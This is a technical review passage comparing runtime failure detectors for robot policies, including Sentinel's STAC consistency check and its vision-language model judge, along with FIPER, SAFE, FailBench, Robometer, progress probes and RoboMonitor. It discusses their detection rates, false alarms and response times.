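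The test results therefore differ for at least three reasons: policies fail in different ways, the spread of actions means different things for different policies, and the length of a rollout raises a detector's score in some tests but not in others. An engineer cannot tell in advance how well STAC will work with a new policy. Calibration will not show this either, because it uses only successes, so finding out requires a trial that includes some real failures.

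### The cost of drawing many samples

Agia and colleagues describe the computation STAC requires as negligible. Their policies were small, and a graphics processor can generate a batch of chunks in parallel. STAC does require little computation compared with a query to a commercial vision-language model. But they ran the detectors on recorded rollouts, so they did not test whether generating the extra samples would delay a moving robot.

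*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* later measured a less favourable time for STAC, 1.45 seconds per prediction with 256 samples, compared with about 0.04 seconds for its own score. The researchers left STAC out of their tests on physical robots because it was so slow. In Close Box, the policy makes a new prediction every 0.8 seconds, so a check that took 1.45 seconds would fall behind, though that task needs only 32 samples.

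Large policies leave less spare computing capacity for drawing samples in parallel. In *SAFE*, drawing ten samples instead of one made π₀ 1.52 times slower and π₀-FAST 2.21 times slower, while SAFE itself added less than a millisecond. Seligmann and colleagues ran STAC only on replays because, with 32 samples, it could not keep up with the robot. They point out that a delay can disturb the robot's movement and lead it into unfamiliar situations, so a slow monitor might cause some of the failures it is supposed to detect. Single-sample methods such as ACC avoid this delay because they reuse the chunk the policy has already produced.

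### Detecting failures or predicting them

Unlike Sentinel, FIPER aims to predict failures early enough for someone to intervene, so it scores each detected failure by how early the alarm came. An alarm at the start of a rollout earns 1 point, one halfway to the time limit earns 0.5, and a missed failure earns 0. The final score is the average of two numbers, the mean points per failure and the true negative rate. A monitor that stopped every rollout immediately would get 0.5, so the useful range of scores is narrow.

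Over five tasks, FIPER scored 0.65 and STAC 0.57. On average, FIPER's alarms came after 30% of the time limit and STAC's after 42%. FIPER detected 92% of failures, compared with 52% for STAC, but its false alarms stopped 35% of successful rollouts, about twice STAC's 17%. On PushT, STAC scored higher, 0.58 to 0.55, even though its alarms came later.

A consistency check such as STAC needs at least two predictions before it can give a warning, and a policy's plans may agree until something goes wrong. SAFE uses the policy's internal features and can give a warning sooner. For π₀-FAST on LIBERO, it identified 40% of the failures after the first time step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so SAFE had probably learned to recognise situations that the policy handles badly. Predicting failures this early depends on having seen similar failures before, which STAC does not require.

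## What does the vision-language model add, and can it be relied on?

Sentinel's second detector is a general vision-language model that examines video for task progression failures, in which the policy acts consistently but does not complete the task. Agia and colleagues tried three commercial models from 2024 without training them further: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

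### How the model judges progress

Each query contains the video so far, at about one image per second, and a text that gives the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The task description is detailed. For Push Chair, it specifies that the seat should end up under the table and that the chair should move in a fairly straight line without rotating. The text asks the model to answer in four steps:

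1. Write questions whose answers would fully describe how the robot and the relevant objects moved.
2. Answer these questions in visual detail.
3. Use the answers and the elapsed time to assess whether the robot will finish in time.
4. Conclude with "ok" or "failure".

The model described the video more accurately when it wrote its own questions than when the researchers supplied them.

The model needs the elapsed time because a half-closed box may mean that the robot is still working or that it has stalled. A half-closed box is no cause for concern after 5 of 24 seconds, but it is after 22. The prompt also instructs the model to answer "failure" only if the robot is unlikely to finish in time. This should prevent some false alarms, but it delays correct ones.

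In Cover Object, two robot arms lay a cloth over a box. The basic prompt caused too many false alarms there, so Agia and colleagues added two versions of it. One includes a video of a successful rollout, and the other includes images of the finished task. The model answers all three prompts, and the majority decides. If each answer is correct with probability *p* and the errors are independent, the majority is correct with probability

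*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three answers are each correct with probability *p* = 0.8 and their errors are independent, a majority vote is correct with probability of about 0.90. But three answers from one model about one video are unlikely to be independent. Used on their own, the three prompts detected 79%, 94% and 76% of failures. With independent errors, the vote would have detected about 93%, but it detected 85%, so the prompts tended to miss the same failures. The vote was still more accurate overall (90%) than any single prompt (82% to 86%).

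### What the two detectors achieved together

Two tests combined familiar conditions with unfamiliar ones that mostly produce task progression failures. The unfamiliar conditions were new box positions in Cover Object and, in Close Box, boxes so unlike those in the demonstrations that the policy never succeeded with them. The table also includes the Close Box test for erratic failures and the real-robot test. Each cell gives the share of failures detected, followed by the false alarm rate.

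| Test | STAC | Vision-language model | Sentinel (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover Object, task progression | 12% / 7% | 85% / 7% (Claude) | 88% / 11% |
| Close Box, task progression | 65% / 3% | 88% / 11% (GPT-4o) | 96% / 14% |
| Close Box, erratic | 99% / 6% | 77% / 9% (GPT-4o) | 100% / 13% |
| Push Chair, real robot | 80% / 10% | 90% / 0% (GPT-4o) | 100% / 10% |

On Cover Object, nearly all of the failure detection came from the vision-language model. The robot released the cloth too early in a smooth, consistent movement, which STAC could not detect but which was easy to see on video. In the Close Box test for task progression failures, each detector caught failures that the other missed. GPT-4o was weakest on erratic failures, which Agia and colleagues consider harder to see.

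The false alarm rates in the first two rows come almost entirely from familiar conditions. In unfamiliar conditions the policy almost never succeeded, so there were few successes to stop by mistake. The erratic Close Box test is more informative about false alarms in unfamiliar conditions, because the policy often succeeded with the unfamiliar boxes. GPT-4o stopped 5% of those successes, and Sentinel stopped 10%.

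The Push Chair test consisted of ten successful and ten failed rollouts. STAC detected eight of the failures and GPT-4o detected nine. Because they missed different ones, together they detected all ten, with one false alarm. With so few rollouts, the 95% intervals for the combination extend down to 69% for the detection rate and up to 45% for the false alarm rate. GPT-4o also detected only one more failure than STAC, and the combination only one more than GPT-4o.

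The paper's main claims are that Sentinel detects over 97% of failures, and 18% more than either detector alone. Both figures combine results from several tasks. In each of the four tests, Sentinel detected at most ten percentage points more failures than the better of its two detectors, and on Cover Object it detected 88%. The 18% gain applies to someone who must choose one detector for every task, since STAC alone would have missed most failures on Cover Object and GPT-4o alone would have missed almost a quarter of erratic failures on Close Box.

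### How much depends on the choice of model

The three models performed very differently. The table shows the share of successful rollouts in which each model raised no false alarm when given either the latest image alone or the whole video with the basic prompt. The Close Box figures come from the test for erratic failures.

| Model | Close Box, image | Close Box, video | Cover Object, image | Cover Object, video |
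|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 91% | 7% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 35% | 82% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 55% | 5% | 0% |

With a single image of the closed box, the models could not tell where the lids had been or whether they had moved, so they answered "failure" once the time was up. Agia and colleagues conclude that the model must see the whole video. This is clearly true for Close Box, but on Cover Object, video made little difference to false alarms. Claude did almost as well with one image as with video, perhaps because one image can show whether a cloth covers a box. The other two models did badly with both.

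GPT-4o was the best model on one simulated task, but it was useless on the other because it would have stopped 95% of successful rollouts. Agia and colleagues find the difference hard to explain, but suggest that some models may give too much weight to the last images of a long video, or may have been trained on fewer images like the simulator's. GPT-4o's good result on Push Chair fits the second explanation, since real photographs are probably closer to its training data.

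Sentinel's main results use GPT-4o for Close Box and Claude for Cover Object, the models that did best on each task's test rollouts. Agia and colleagues describe no separate set of rollouts for choosing the model, so the published figures are probably somewhat better than an engineer should expect on a new task. The engineer could avoid the worst choices by running each model on the successful rollouts already collected for calibration. That check would have shown GPT-4o's false alarms on Cover Object, but not how many failures a model misses.

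### Do the alarms come in time?

Agia and colleagues queried the model only twice per rollout. They argue that not much changes between frequent queries, that commercial models are expensive, and that task progression failures are rarely urgent. Fewer queries also mean fewer chances for a false alarm.

As a result, most of its alarms came close to the deadline. On Cover Object, which has a 13-second limit, the three-prompt vote raised its alarms at 12.0 seconds on average. On Close Box, which has a 24-second limit, GPT-4o's average was between 21 and 22 seconds. These averages fit one query about halfway through the rollout and another in its final second, with most alarms coming from the later query.

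These times also exclude GPT-4o's response time, which averaged 14.0 seconds. The researchers used recorded rollouts, so they could count an alarm as raised at the point in the recording when they queried the model. On a moving robot, the reply to a query made 11 seconds into Close Box would typically arrive at 25 seconds, after the rollout had ended. With that delay, the model would rarely have stopped the robot before the deadline in either simulated task.

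Agia and colleagues did not compare the model with a simple timer, so what it adds must be inferred from their figures. At the deadline, every unfinished rollout is by definition a failure. If the robot has another way to recognise that it has finished, such as a sensor on the lids, a timer that sounds at the deadline would catch every failure without a false alarm. It would sound only about a second later than most of the model's alarms. Without such a sensor, a timer cannot distinguish a closed box from an open one. Successful rollouts also reached the final query, since a false alarm that Agia and colleagues print as an example came when the time had just run out. In these tests, the model therefore mainly checked whether the robot had completed the task, and it gave little early warning. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* makes the related point about evaluation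 that a monitor that always waits until the last moment will probably be accurate but cannot predict a failure before it happens.

### Why either detector can stop the robot

Agia and colleagues give three reasons for letting either detector stop the robot. First, this rule treats both kinds of failure as equally important. Finding better weights might require examples of failure, and those weights might not suit new failures. Second, engineers can easily interpret the results because they can see which detector raised the alarm. Third, STAC does not have to wait for a reply from a remote server.

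Using both detectors can also increase false alarms. In the worst case, they stop different successful rollouts and their false alarm rates add up. This happened in the Close Box test for task progression failures, where rates of 3% and 11% became 14%. In the test for erratic failures, adding GPT-4o to STAC raised the detection rate from 99% to 100% but also raised the false alarm rate from 6% to 13%, so overall accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. On Cover Object, Sentinel was slightly less accurate than Claude alone (88% against 90%). The second detector is worth its false alarms if a missed failure would have serious consequences and nobody knows which kind of failure to expect.

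FIPER, the monitor from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, instead raises an alarm only when both of its signals indicate a failure. When either signal alone could raise the alarm, FIPER detected every failure but stopped 95% of the runs that would have succeeded, compared with 35% when both were required. The paper still recommends letting either signal raise the alarm, with stricter thresholds, where a failure could injure someone or damage expensive equipment.

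Requiring both signals works for FIPER because unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions tend to occur in the same failures. But Sentinel's two detectors are meant to catch different failures. On Cover Object, STAC detected only 12% of failures, so a rule that required both detectors to flag a failure could not have detected more than that.

The either-detector rule can also improve accuracy. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combined a detector that judges the current camera images with one that predicts the result of the robot's next actions. With the policy π₀ on the LIBERO benchmark, the two detectors had balanced accuracies of 84% and 83% separately and 87% together, and the combined alarms came earlier. Unlike Sentinel's detectors, both learned from failed rollouts.

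After an alarm, Sentinel leaves the robot stopped. It does not try to recover, so a person or another program must decide whether to retry, reset the scene or give up.

### How accurate are newer models?

Agia and colleagues expected better models to improve Sentinel. In the broadest later test, *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) asked 13 models whether each of 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources had succeeded. This should be easier than Sentinel's task, since the attempts were complete and the models did not have to forecast anything. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, still reached only 77% balanced accuracy, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, so the newest models may do better.

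Accuracy depended mainly on what the model had to see. The models did well when the outcome was clear from where an object had moved, but none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks, where success may depend on whether a part is fully inserted. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to answer "success". A monitor with this bias would miss failures, whereas GPT-4o raised false alarms on Cover Object. More reasoning did not correct the bias toward "success".

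A majority vote among the three best models reached 78%, compared with 76% for the best model alone, but cost about three times as much. Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome gave a similar gain, raising Gemini 3 Flash from 77% to 80%.

Training a model to judge robots has produced mixed results. In *FailBench*, all five specialised failure detectors did worse than the general models they were built from. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a judge with 27 billion parameters on about 52,600 records of robot attempts. The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 95% on new attempts by a type of robot it had seen in training. On robots and laboratories it had not seen, its ROC-AUC was 89, slightly below the original model's 90. Specialised training may therefore help a company that monitors one type of robot, but there is little evidence that it makes a better general monitor.

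### Faster monitors for running robots

Reply time is no longer a major obstacle, because researchers now use much smaller models on local hardware. One is Robometer, a vision-language model with four billion parameters, trained on robot videos to estimate progress. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it took 0.11 seconds per query. After further training on rollouts from the same policies, its balanced accuracy was 74% for one policy and 83% for another. It gave some failed rollouts fairly high progress scores, perhaps because it missed small visual differences.

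In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested Robometer on 600 simulated rollouts of the vision-language-action model π₀.₅. A query took 0.55 seconds on their hardware. The table shows how many failures each monitor had detected by the middle and by the end of the episode, at a 5% false alarm rate.

| Monitor | ROC-AUC | Detected by halfway | Detected by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
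| Robometer, without further training | 78 | 8% | 33% |
| Robometer, trained further on successes and failures | 92 | 34% | 72% |
| Progress probe, trained only on successes | 91 | 19% | 64% |

STAC did no better than chance in the same test, with a ROC-AUC of 48. Robometer missed two thirds of the failures when used without further training, which is how Sentinel uses its vision-language models.

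The progress probe is the method that Bhardwaj and colleagues propose, and it needs no external model. It is a linear formula that estimates, from the policy's own internal activations, what fraction of the task remains. The monitor compares this with the fraction that would remain in a successful rollout of average length:

score = estimated fraction remaining − (1 − elapsed time / average successful time)

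The probe raises an alarm if the robot falls too far behind. The calculation takes about 0.03 milliseconds, while a query to Robometer takes more than 10,000 times as long. But the score also depends on elapsed time. Once a rollout has lasted 1.5 times the average, the score is 0.5 even if the probe estimates that nothing remains to be done. Part of the probe's success may therefore come from the length of failed rollouts.

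*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence from a running robot. Its monitor is also a vision-language model, with four billion parameters, and it examines the latest camera images and answers in about 0.2 seconds. It identifies the current stage of the task and detects failures and completion. An alarm triggers a recovery routine that engineers have prepared.

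In 40 trials of a real two-armed robot packing reels into a box, RoboMonitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. In 40 simulated trials of sorting tools, it detected 11 of 12 failures, and the robot recovered from all 11. It triggered no unnecessary recoveries in either set. These results cover only two tasks. Both appeared in the monitor's training data, which included labelled failures.

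On a harder set of recordings from four tasks, Ajith and colleagues compared RoboMonitor with Gemini Robotics ER 2, a general model for robots that Google DeepMind released in July 2026. They gave the Gemini model a few labelled examples in its prompt but did not train it further. The Gemini model's average precision for failures, which summarises the precision–recall curve, was 0.33. RoboMonitor reached 0.46 after training on 52 labelled episodes and 0.72 after training on 100. Even with a recent model, reliable monitoring during a task seems to require training on that task, including on examples of failure.
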